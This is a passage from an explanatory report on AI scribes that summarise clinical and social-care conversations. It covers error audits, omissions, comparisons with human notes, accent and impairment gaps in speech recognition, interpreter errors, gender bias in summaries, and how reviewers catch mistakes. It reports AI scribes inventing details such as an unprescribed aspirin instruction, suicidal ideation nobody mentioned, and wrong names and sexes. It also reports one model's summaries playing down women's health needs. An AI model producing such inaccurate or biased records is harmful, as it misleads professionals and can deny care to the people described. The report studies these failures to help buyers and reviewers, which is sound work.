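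The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the notes. They rated each error in the rest from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if left uncorrected. Nineteen notes (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. One included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the physician hadn't proposed, and another wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes.

The California physicians reported omissions in 18% of notes, while the sentence-by-sentence study implies a rate of 98%, but the two groups of reviewers were doing different jobs. Tortus's reviewers went through the transcript line by line and marked every relevant sentence that the note lacked. The California physicians had no transcript. They usually rated a note about four hours after the visit, reporting whether it left out anything they would have included. They knew better than an outsider what mattered for that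 patient, but they couldn't report a remark they had forgotten. The 18% is therefore probably an undercount, while the 98% reflects many details that a busy physician would happily leave out.

The sample may also be skewed. The physicians were early adopters, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes the researchers had asked for (the median was 11). They might have skipped the rating on their busiest days, when they would also have had the least time to repeat things clearly for the recording.

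The large randomised trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, can't settle the matter, because the researchers didn't audit the notes.

### The audit of three scribes

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published the most detailed count of errors so far. They gave all three products the same 142 consultations, of which 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients and 45 were simulated American visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves and, in 30 of them, planted details that scribes tend to get wrong.

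Scribe A worked from transcripts, and scribes B and C worked from audio. Scribe A produced two notes per consultation, one for each of two templates. One consultation is missing for A and B, which leaves 565 notes.

AI models then looked for errors in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, went through every note 12 times. Eleven of these passes each looked for one type of error, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they produced 13,678 candidate errors.
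2. The same model rated the importance of each candidate. The 5,898 that it rated high or medium went forward.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately compared each candidate with the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject it if there was any defensible reason to do so. Both rejected 4,663 candidates and both upheld 423.
4. GPT-5.4 decided the 812 cases on which they disagreed, and upheld 195.

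This left 618 verified failures in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Several passes could find the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that the 618 failures correspond to about 265 distinct errors. Double counting doesn't affect the 31.3%, because each note counts once however many failures it has.

Five groups account for more than half of the failures:

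| Type of error | Verified failures | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines missing or wrong | 111 | 47 | 33 |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 |
| Diagnosis missing, though the clinician stated it | 53 | 32 | 22 |
| "Yesterday" and similar words turned into a calendar date | 44 | 20 | 17 |
| Examination findings recorded for a remote consultation | 42 | 13 | 10 |

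In the first group, a clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. Another note replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with the blood-pressure drug nifedipine. In the second group, a note called a patient who gave his name as John Smith "a 32-year-old woman". In one of the smaller groups, a clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics and the note listed both as prescribed.

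Some of these errors would be rarer in normal use, when a tool has the date of the consultation and may have the patient's record. Without the failures involving invented identities and converted dates, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8% (20.8% to 29.0%). It doesn't fall further because most of the affected notes also had another failure. Fox and colleagues warn against treating 24.8% as the rate for a tool that is connected to patient records. A record might also prevent other errors or introduce new ones.

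The audit found failures in 18.3% of the notes from consultations with planted difficulties, compared with 43.4% of the notes from recordings with British clinicians, so the planted difficulties didn't inflate its overall rate. That rate therefore depends on the audit's mix of consultations. Most of Tortus's test conversations came from the same British collection. At most 36% of its notes contained a hallucination, which is not far from the 43.4% of the audit's notes from that collection that had a failure of any kind.

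Two clinicians checked samples of the models' decisions without knowing what the models had decided. The lead author, a physician, agreed with 20 of 21 verified failures, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a different sample. Few of the 618 are therefore likely to be false alarms, but the samples were small, so the true share of correct findings could be as low as about 76%.

The clinicians also saw 13 candidates that the models had rated as important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be genuine errors. In total, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. Nearly everything the models flagged may have been a real error, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a possible error. The check can't distinguish between these explanations because it included no items known not to be errors.

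The true number of errors could be well above the audit's count. The count excludes any error that none of the 12 passes noticed, and nobody reviewed the 7,780 candidates that the importance rating removed. The researchers ran the process only once, so they don't know how much the total would vary between runs. The conversations were all in English and involved no real patients, and real consultations are longer and messier.

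The researchers work for Composo, which sells tools for examining error rates and so has an interest in the conclusion that buyers need to examine them more closely. They didn't use any of Composo's products in the audit, and they published their prompts and all the verified failures, with the supporting passages from the transcripts. They didn't name the scribes or publish their notes, so nobody else can check the results for a particular scribe.

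### The same errors under a more lenient rule

Fox and colleagues then measured how much their result depended on the instruction to reject candidates. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, containing 1,295 candidate errors, with the same evidence and settings. This time they told it to uphold an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note went on file, even if it was minor or arguable.

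| Reviewer and instruction | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and the tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The strict rule makes it harder to count something as an error, so the scribes look better under it. The lenient review upheld every candidate error that the full panel of models had upheld, plus 889 more.

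Two sentences in Ruth's draft show how this can happen. Under either instruction, a reviewer should uphold the invented support group as an error, because nothing in the conversation supports it. Reviewers could disagree about "Sam said that he feels safe at home". A strict reviewer could defend it as a fair paraphrase, since Ruth asked whether he felt safe and he said "mm-hm". A lenient reviewer, like most social workers, would probably want it changed.

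The biggest change was for text under the wrong heading. The strict panel upheld 4.3% of these candidates and the lenient review upheld 88.5%. A colleague who reads only the section on medicines may miss information placed elsewhere, but it is easy to argue that no real error occurred because someone reading the whole note will still find it.

Reasonable people disagree about what a note should contain, so neither 28% nor 97% is the true error rate. For everyday use, the lenient rule seems closer to how clinicians think, because the two clinicians who checked the audit accepted all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw. But those 13 came from the candidates the models had rated as important, so they are weak evidence about minor ones. The strict rule is better for identifying errors that are hard to dispute, such as a wrong dose.

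The measured error rate also depended on which model checked the notes. With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 did. If a hospital changed its checking model, its measured error rate could therefore double without any change in the scribe.

Suppliers' own studies also found that error rates varied with what counted as an error and how the notes were checked. Fox and colleagues cite one supplier's study in which the share of notes flagged for hallucinations fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reviewers accepted reasonable clinical inferences as supported. In another supplier's study, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

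### Why studies disagree about omissions

Omissions made up 23.1% of the failures in the three-scribe audit, but 54% to 86% in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compared with their own. In one of those earlier audits, by Biro and colleagues, the same reviewers judged two products, and omissions were 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Products therefore differ, but the strict rule explains much of the three-scribe audit's low figure.

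A model can check a suspected fabrication by searching the transcript. To uphold a suspected omission, it has to decide that the missing fact belonged in the note, and there is often a defensible reason for leaving it out. The strict panel upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. If it had upheld both at the same rate, omissions would have been the largest class of error.

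The audit also counted a fact as missing only if it appeared nowhere in the note. A model reviewed a sample of 40 rejected omissions and classified ten as rejected for this reason. Other researchers count a fact as missing if it isn't in the section where a reader would look for it. Under that rule, a drug allergy that appears only in the patient's social history is an omission.

One error type's share of all errors can also mislead because it depends on how many other errors there are. If a supplier halves its tool's hallucinations but not its omissions, omissions become a larger share of the errors even though the notes have improved. The share of notes with an omission avoids this problem. It was 15.4% in the audit, close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues found. The agreement may be a coincidence, since one figure came from physicians rating their own notes from memory and the other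 from a debate between models reviewing transcripts.

### Comparisons with notes that people write

People also make mistakes in notes, so an AI scribe's error rate means little without a human error rate for the same conversations. The three-scribe audit doesn't include one, but Palm and colleagues do. They used recordings of real visits from Suki's own customers in October 2024. For each visit, a specialist who hadn't met the patient wrote a note from the recording and transcript. Reviewers then scored the specialist's note and the AI scribe's note, and answered yes or no to whether any inaccuracies were hallucinations.

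Reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01), and bias towards Suki probably doesn't explain it, since the company's own staff reported this unfavourable result. The 20% is surprisingly high for specialists who had a transcript. Reviewers may have counted some reasonable inferences as hallucinations, which would inflate the 31% too.

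The AI notes scored higher than the physicians' notes for thoroughness (4.22 vs 3.80 out of 5) but lower for brevity (3.72 vs 4.40). Overall, reviewers preferred the AI note in 47% of cases and the physician's in 39%. A hospital that asks its staff which notes they prefer could therefore choose the ones with more hallucinations.

Only one physician wrote the notes for each specialty, so an unusually good or bad writer could shift that specialty's result. In obstetrics and gynaecology, one reviewer preferred the physician's notes in 88% of cases, while a cardiology reviewer preferred the AI notes in 70%. The researchers also excluded most of the 930 visits they screened because the recordings contained identifying details, such as a name, workplace or town. The remaining visits may be simpler than average.

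Reddy and colleagues found a much larger human advantage. Three people and 11 AI scribes wrote notes on each visit, and six raters scored each note, according to NEJM Clinician. The AI notes scored lower than the human notes for all five visits and on all ten aspects of quality. The gap was largest for a visit about acute back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes 20.3, HealthDay reported. That recording had background noise, according to epocrates. Two of the other recordings had speakers with accents, and one had someone speaking through a medical mask, The Hospitalist reported.

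Both studies used versions of the same questionnaire, but AI notes beat the physicians' on thoroughness and organisation only in Suki's study. O'Kane and colleagues also conclude from earlier studies that AI notes tend to score well on these measures. Audio quality may partly explain the difference. Suki's study excluded recordings too poor to transcribe, whereas the Veterans study deliberately made several of its recordings difficult, and people are good at following speech through noise. The Veterans study also averaged scores across 11 products, some of which may have been weak.

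The questionnaire may also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' scores on it had a correlation of only 0.07, so the score depended mostly on who was rating. Averaging six raters helps, and rater differences can hardly explain a gap of 23 points. But a smaller gap, such as the 4.25 for physicians and 4.20 for AI in Suki's overall scores, isn't a good reason to choose one over the other.

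Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians write notes from transcripts. Those notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the AI notes but fewer omissions. They describe their best AI set-ups as better than people, based on an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human note. Those set-ups omitted 2 to 3.5 details per note, including minor ones. The comparison is weak because different reviewers produced the earlier figures using a different rule.

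In practice, an organisation chooses between an AI draft that a professional has corrected and a note that the same professional writes from memory, perhaps at the end of the day. None of these comparisons matches that choice, because the human writers worked from recordings with no patients waiting, and the AI drafts were unedited. If Ruth wrote up the visit that evening, she might forget Mina's remark about Sunday, or she might remember it better than anything else Mina said. No study in the table tested social workers.

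### Which rates a buyer can compare

Two error rates are comparable if they come from the same conversations, use the same unit and result from the same review. Suki's 31% is therefore comparable with the physicians' 20% in the same study. But the 11.5% from California comes from physicians rating their own notes from memory, so the difference between it and Suki's 31% isn't evidence that Suki's scribe hallucinates more than the one used there.

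Comparisons within a study can also mislead if the products received different inputs. In the three-scribe audit, 21.3% of scribe A's notes had a verified failure, compared with 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. But A worked from written transcripts, so it couldn't make speech-recognition errors. Excluding invented identities and dates from the count also reversed the order of B and C, to 31.9% and 30.3%. For these reasons, Fox and colleagues don't rank the products.

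Councils and hospitals can't work out from these studies which scribe on the market is the most accurate. The studies that compared several products don't name them. Ha and colleagues number theirs from 1 to 6, and the Veterans study doesn't disclose its 11 suppliers. The large randomised trial names its two products but has no audited error rate for either.

Fox and colleagues point out that NHS England requires organisations to obtain a supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but there is no agreed method for calculating it. One supplier they cite published a score of 90.2% for capturing information, but counted omissions only if they were major or critical. A buyer should ask what unit the rate is based on, whether reviewers had the recording, and which kinds of error they left out, because a lower rate may only reflect more lenient reviewing.

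A better option is to run the competing products on the same recordings and have the same people review all the notes under one written rule, ideally with some notes by the organisation's own staff mixed in. The comparison also needs enough notes. The second experiment had 115, and its strict rate of 27.8% had a confidence interval from 20.5% to 36.6%, which is too wide to separate two products whose true rates are ten points apart. A buyer would need around 330 notes from each product to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 25% and 35%, or somewhat fewer if both products summarise the same conversations.

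## Are some people summarised less accurately or less fairly than others?

An average error rate can look acceptable even if a tool works badly for some people. If a council finds errors in 30% of its summaries, the risk may be the same for every family, or it may be twice as high for families with strong accents as for everyone else.

If Mina grew up speaking Bulgarian, speech recognition might get more of her words wrong than Ruth's. If she needed an interpreter, the interpreter's mistakes could end up in the summary. Even with a perfect transcript, the language model might describe a mother's problems differently from a father's. Researchers know much more about unequal speech recognition than about unequal summaries.

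### Whose words speech recognition gets wrong

The best-known evidence is from 2020, when Koenecke and others tested five commercial speech recognition systems. They measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. It averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, as *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) recounts. The gap remained when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary can't explain it.

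Error rates have fallen a lot since then, but the gap remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate with every model. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. Over 2,000 words, that is about 170 errors compared with 56.

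Whisper large-v3 had similar rates for the two groups (10.3% and 9.4%). On a separate set of recordings, however, its error rate for Indian-accented speech was 19.0%, compared with 13.2% for a smaller Whisper model. Half of the errors were added words, the invented text described earlier, and it added them ten times as often as it did for American accents. A supplier that switched to the larger model would improve its average accuracy but make its product worse for speakers with Indian accents.

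Noise can also create a gap between accents that wouldn't show up in a test in a quiet room. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate background noise, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but didn't rise for Canadian ones.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 transcription systems released between 2021 and 2025 and found that the gap between accents shrank reliably over time in only two of eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that the systems transcribed worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese English. Because the researchers picked the worst accent each time, most speakers with a non-standard accent will face a smaller gap. They blame the developers' testing, noting that only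 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports considered accents at all.

The evidence on age is mixed. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites earlier research showing that speech recognition is often less accurate for older adults and children than for other adults. It also cites word error rates of 23% to 34% for older people with memory problems or dementia, compared with 15% to 34% for others of a similar age. But *Voice of India* (2026), a test of speech recognition in Indian languages, found more errors for speakers aged 18 to 22 than for those over 46. Utterance length mattered more than age in that test. Amazon's error rate was 10.5% for utterances longer than five seconds and 18.7% for those under two seconds. Sam's "mm-hm" is at risk of being misrecognised both because of his age and because it is so short.

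Some of the largest gaps affect people with speech impairments. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) compared the standard Whisper large-v3 with a different model they trained further on about 950 hours of impaired speech. The table gives the share of characters each model got wrong, so the figures aren't comparable with the word error rates above.

| Condition | Speakers | Whisper large-v3 | Model trained on impaired speech |
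|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 11 | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| ALS (a form of motor neurone disease) | 10 | 11.6% | 5.0% |
| Down syndrome | 7 | 15.1% | 7.0% |
| Cerebral palsy | 9 | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Stroke | 4 | 20.8% | 8.6% |

These rates are rough because there were so few speakers. For the four people who had had a stroke, Whisper's true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 42%. The extra training clearly helps overall, but not enough for everyone. Among the 26 people Whisper transcribed worst, a model with this training still got 31% of the characters wrong in sentences it hadn't been trained on, so a summary based on such a transcript could be largely guesswork.

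None of these tests shows how many of the errors reach a summary, but *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) gives a hint. It tested two recent voice models, gpt-realtime-2 and gemini-3.1-flash-live, on spoken questions. They answered 93.8% and 94.6% correctly for speakers with a general American accent, and 88.1% and 89.8% for speakers with a Mandarin accent. Speakers with a Mandarin accent therefore got nearly twice as many wrong answers.

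### When the interpreter makes a mistake

In an interpreted conversation, most things are said twice, once in each language, and the two versions don't always match. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, tested how two AI scribes handle these mismatches. Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out five scripted consultations as patient, clinician and interpreter. The scripts contained 20 deliberate interpreting errors, half made when interpreting the patient and half when interpreting the clinician.

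One scribe carried 11 of the 20 errors into its notes (55%) and the other carried 12 (60%). Errors in the patient's words were much more likely to reach the notes (8 and 10 out of 10) than errors in the clinician's (3 and 2 out of 10). In one case, the patient said they didn't hear very well and sometimes had a ringing in one ear. The interpreter passed on only the ringing, and one note then recorded "no other hearing problems".

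With only 20 errors, a result of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. The totals also depend on classification, and would have been 9 and 11 if the researchers hadn't counted cases where the scribe recorded an unsupported denial. Some omissions that seemed to come from the interpreter may have been the scribe's own, because summaries leave things out anyway. The researchers ran the test in August 2025, so both products have probably changed since.

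A clinician who speaks no Spanish would have done no better with the patient's words, because they would have heard only the interpreter. One of the scribes did slightly better. Its note included a child's wheezing and the yellow crust on a rash, which the interpreter had left out. The software had presumably also processed the Spanish.

Using both languages can hide a mistake, though. In another scenario, the clinician told the patient to take two painkiller tablets every six hours, but the interpreter said every four hours. Both notes recorded six hours. Rabotin and colleagues counted this as an error that the scribes didn't carry over. That is true of the record, but the patient would have gone home with the wrong instruction, and nothing in the note would have shown it. If Mina disputed what Ruth had asked her to do, the summary might record Ruth's words rather than the ones Mina heard.

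There is little other evidence on multilingual conversations. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, most published evaluations of AI scribes involve English-speaking patients and straightforward consultations. In Singapore, patients often switch languages mid-sentence, and relatives join in or translate, which makes it harder to tell who said what.

### The swap test

Accurate transcripts don't guarantee fair summaries. Comparing summaries about women with summaries about men can't settle the matter, because the women and men may have had different problems. A swap test avoids this by changing only the person's gender in a record, for example from "Mrs Smith" to "Mr Smith", and having the same model summarise both versions. For a fair model,

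Pr(summary, if the record is about a woman) = Pr(summary, if the same record is about a man)

for every possible summary. Models vary their wording at random, so two summaries will often differ even if the model is fair. The test therefore needs many pairs, and the researcher looks for differences that consistently go the same way.

The main study of this kind in social care is *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), by Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics. Rickman started with the records of 3,046 older people who received care from a London council between 2010 and 2020. The test used "pen portraits", in which social workers describe a person's needs. Rickman kept those between 200 and 500 words long and removed any that wouldn't make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, then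 rewrote each portrait for the other gender. Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length, which left 617 pairs.

Four models summarised them: Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and two older models from 2019, BART and T5. Each model summarised both versions of each record at six different length limits, for a total of 29,616 summaries. Rickman compared them in three ways:

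- **Tone.** Two programs scored how positive or negative each sentence was. Rickman rejected a third program because it gave different scores to identical texts about women and men.
- **Themes.** Rickman counted words related to physical health, mental health and physical appearance, as well as subjective words such as "dirty" and "rude".
- **Individual words.** A difference counted only if it was significant in two separate statistical tests, with a correction for the large number of words tested.

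Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any of these measures. BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most. Gemma's summaries of men had a more negative tone. They also contained 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health than its summaries of women, although the records were otherwise the same. Some of the individual words differed much more:

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
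|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

The word "text" is so common because Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man. From one record, it wrote that an 84-year-old man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". For the female version of the same record, it wrote that "she is independent and able to maintain her personal care". In another pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications".

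The word counts are better evidence of bias than pairs like these, because a search through thousands of randomly varying summaries would find some striking pairs for any model. Rickman also checked whether Gemma was inventing illnesses for men rather than leaving out women's. A search for 54 medical terms across all the summaries found only 18 invented cases, so omission explains most of the difference. Rickman repeated the test on around 400 artificial case notes and got similar results.

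Councils allocate care according to need, so a social worker who read only Gemma's summaries might give a woman less help than a man in the same position. The study didn't test this, and an in-person assessment could correct the impression. Rickman told the Guardian that nobody knows which models councils use, so its headline, *AI tools used by English councils downplay women’s health issues, study finds* (2025), went further than the evidence. Google replied that the study had tested the first generation of Gemma, which was already in its third, and that Google had never said the model should be used for medical purposes.

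The records were also short written texts rather than conversations. Domestic violence is hard to swap between genders, so Rickman excluded every record that mentioned it, which would have included Mina's.

### Newer models and recorded conversations

No one seems to have published a repeat of Rickman's test on current models or on summaries of recorded care visits. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) offers software that runs a similar test on artificial hospital notes and uses language models to compare the summaries.

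The closest evidence on conversations comes from *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026), in which three small models summarised transcripts of 154 life-story interviews with Black and white Americans. With two of the models, the summaries matched the meaning of the interviews more closely for white men than for some of the other groups. With the third, they matched it least closely for Black men. The interviewees told different stories, so the models may not be the only cause of these differences.

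The researchers also summarised the same interviews after adding a sentence to the prompt that gave the speaker's race and gender. This comes closer to a swap test, because the story stays the same. When the prompt identified the speaker as a Black man, all three models were less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among his core values. With one model, "hard work" appeared more often for white men and less often for white women. The researchers say many of the differences were small.

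Three psychology students who knew the interviews then read summaries of eight of them. One summary attributed a "hatred for white people" to a Black interviewee who had only described having few good experiences with them. The students also found that the models played down or left out painful events for speakers of all kinds. One woman had talked at length about being sexually abused as a child, and her summary didn't mention it. Subbiah and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models avoid such subjects. Such omissions would be dangerous in social work even if they were equally common for every group, because they would most affect the people with the most serious things to report.

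Most audits of newer models look at answers to medical questions rather than summaries. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports an audit that used 4,806 pairs of questions differing only in the patient's identity, and found accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 percentage points between groups across 12 models. These gaps make bias in summaries more plausible, but answering a question requires a judgment that summarising may not.

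A swap test can also miss unfairness that comes from how people talk. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical language models become less accurate when patients describe an illness in their own way, even if the text never mentions their race or income. Changing "Mrs" to "Mr" in Mina's transcript would not change her way of speaking.

### Why a small pilot would probably miss the gap

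Suppose a tool makes an error in 30% of summaries for most people but in 40% for people with a strong accent, who make up a tenth of the families in a pilot. If the pilot covers 200 visits, only 20 of them involve the smaller group. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far it is likely to stray by chance, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 180) ≈ 0.115

or 11.5 percentage points, which is more than the real gap of ten. The pilot would have only about a one-in-seven chance of finding a statistically significant difference. To have an 80% chance, the council would need about 2,070 visits, around 207 of them with the smaller group. It could reduce the total to about 700 by deliberately recruiting 350 from each group.

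Even these numbers hold only if each visit involves a different person. Ten recordings of the same man reveal little about other people with his accent, so Nguyen and colleagues advise developers to count speakers rather than recordings.

Real pilots are often much smaller. *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) followed 12 Dutch family doctors through 535 consultations, about half of them from the period with an AI scribe. The doctors said summaries tended to be worse when patients switched languages or several people took part. However, the study didn't measure accuracy separately for these patients, and a language barrier kept some patients out of the interviews. The Home Office's asylum pilot made only a limited check of outcomes by nationality.

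A council could ask people with different accents to read the same script in an ordinary living room with the television on, then count how many of the important facts reached each summary. Because the facts are the same every time, this swap test for voices could teach the council more than a comparison of real visits, with fewer recordings. The script should be new to the supplier. Nguyen and colleagues found an error rate of 2.6% for sentences that were in their model's training data and 6.4% for new ones, even though none of the speakers were in that data. For interpreted visits, someone who speaks both languages has to compare the summary with what each person said and what each person was told.

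A swap test on text also needs a measure of how much summaries vary when the input stays the same. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that rank emergency patients by urgency, measured this variation directly. It also changed the patient's gender and name separately, because a new name can suggest a different race or background as well as gender. Like Rickman, it left out conditions that only one sex can have, so a council would still need people to review real summaries about pregnancy or domestic violence.

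### Human note-takers are biased too

People wrote biased records long before AI scribes existed. According to a large study cited in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, between 42.8% and 59.1% of clinical notes contained stigmatising language, depending on the type of note. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* found that Black patients giving birth were more likely than white patients to have such language in their notes, but also more likely to have language that respected their preferences and autonomy.

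The words used to describe a patient can affect their treatment. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* cites evidence that clinicians have more negative attitudes towards a "substance abuser" than towards someone with a "substance use disorder", and are less likely to offer the first appropriate treatment. It also warns that models trained on people's notes may repeat this language.

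A biased tool could therefore still be an improvement on a more biased professional. As *Beyond Time Saved* argues, researchers should ask whether AI scribes increase, reduce or change existing disparities. To find out, they would need to compare human and AI notes on the same conversations, separately for each group of patients. The comparisons in the previous section didn't report results by patient group.

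A model's bias is worse than a social worker's in one respect. Social workers don't all share the same prejudices, but a council that uses one model for all its visits repeats the same bias in every record. People who have faced discrimination may also be especially likely to hold back when software is recording them, according to Durham University's description of a *Lancet* article by Angela Woods and two colleagues.

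But a model is much easier to test than a person. Ruth would notice if she were asked to summarise 617 pairs of nearly identical records, whereas Rickman ran this test on four models and found one that passed. A council that ran the same test before buying could choose a model that passed or ask the supplier to fix one that failed.

A model can pass this test and still produce an unfair summary if the record it works from is unfair. If a social worker understated a woman's needs in the original record, the male version understates them by just as much. A model that summarises both versions faithfully will pass, but the woman's summary will still understate her needs.

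## Do human reviewers and automated checkers catch the errors?

Nearly every organisation that uses a summarisation tool relies on a professional to read each draft, correct it and take responsibility for it. In tests on texts with known errors, reviewers missed roughly 40% to 75% of the errors on average. Software can check every summary in seconds and is fairly good at finding invented statements, but it misses most omissions.

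### What reviewers do with a draft

Official guidance on AI scribes consistently requires clinicians to verify the notes but differs on what verifying involves, according to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of such documents. One document asks the clinician to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete". Manitoba's medical regulator asks doctors to "verify and validate" AI-generated content before it enters a patient's record. Neither phrase specifies whether Ruth should compare her draft with the transcript or rely on her memory of the visit.

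Few studies measure how long reviewing takes. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulated consultations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

*AUTOSUMM* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that the bank NatWest built to summarise conversations between customers and advisers. It handles about 12,000 conversations a month for more than 300 advisers. The bank analysed over 300 summaries from a two-week period and found that advisers had left 89% unedited, made minor changes such as fixing grammar or adding context to 8.5%, corrected a few words in 1.5%, and rewritten key sentences in 1%.

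This may mean that the summaries were good, but an adviser who files a summary without reading it also makes no edits. The bank started counting edits because advisers in the pilot couldn't consistently give feedback on each summary, which suggests that they had little time. In a separate exercise, 22 advisers rated more than 150 summaries for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and 85% of the summaries got the top rating. That is better evidence of quality, but it can't show how many errors the advisers missed.

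### How many errors reviewers miss

To measure missed errors, researchers need texts whose errors they already know. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) collected the published results in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. In one experiment, physicians without the source document reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, with similar rates for false statements and omissions. In another study, clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions.

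Twelve radiologists did somewhat better at finding words missing from reports, catching 61.8% on average, though individuals ranged from 42% to 92%. Their task was easier because a sentence with a missing word often looks wrong by itself, whereas Ruth's draft reads normally even though it omits Daniel's visit on Sunday.

None of these experiments tested people reviewing a summary of a conversation they had just taken part in. Ruth has an advantage over the physicians because she was in the room. But she might also remember so clearly that Daniel came on Sunday that she doesn't notice the draft omits it.

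O'Kane and colleagues cite a more encouraging result, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But misheard words are usually easier to spot than a language model's fluent errors.

People may also check less carefully when a tool usually works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. In their audit of three AI scribes, Fox and colleagues note that delegates at a workshop run by Britain's medicines regulator raised the same concern about such tools.

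A better tool doesn't always lead to better records. Suppose a tool makes an error in 30 of every 100 drafts and reviewers catch half of them, so 15 drafts are filed with an error. If a new version makes errors in only 20 drafts, but reviewers trust it more and catch only a quarter of them, 15 drafts are still filed with an error.

Reviewers with limited time can at least concentrate on the riskiest places. Based on their audit, Fox and colleagues advise clinicians to check:

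- allergies, medicines and doses;
- any physical examination, and whether it could have happened in that consultation;
- the patient's name and sex, if the tool didn't take them from a record;
- the diagnosis, if the clinician told the patient one;
- tests and prescriptions that the note records as done when the clinician only proposed them.

Social workers would need a different list. Ruth's might include who has been in the home, what the child said in his own words, and who agreed to do what.

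### The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews

*Scribe and prejudice?*, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute in February 2026, is the main evidence on how social workers review summaries. It draws on 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, carried out between spring and autumn 2025, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care. The institute's Oliver Bruff told the CELCIS webinar that most interviewees were social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were managers who buy or evaluate the tools and experts from companies and universities.

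Some social workers reviewed drafts line by line and took so long that the tool saved them no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors and then pasted the text into the council's system. Bruff said there was very little consensus on what meaningful human review should look like.

*Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), reports that one social worker found a draft that "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the person had "at no point" talked about it. Bruff said the social worker removed the statement before the record reached the council's system. If it had stayed, later readers might have treated the person as a suicide risk, and the person might never have known why.

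A social worker who remembers the conversation will probably notice an error that serious, even in a quick read. Other problems that interviewees described are easier to miss. Some drafts contained the wrong people's names. Irrelevant details, such as the weather or somebody's pets, distracted from what mattered, which in one example was the parents' intense arguments and the child's distress. One social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

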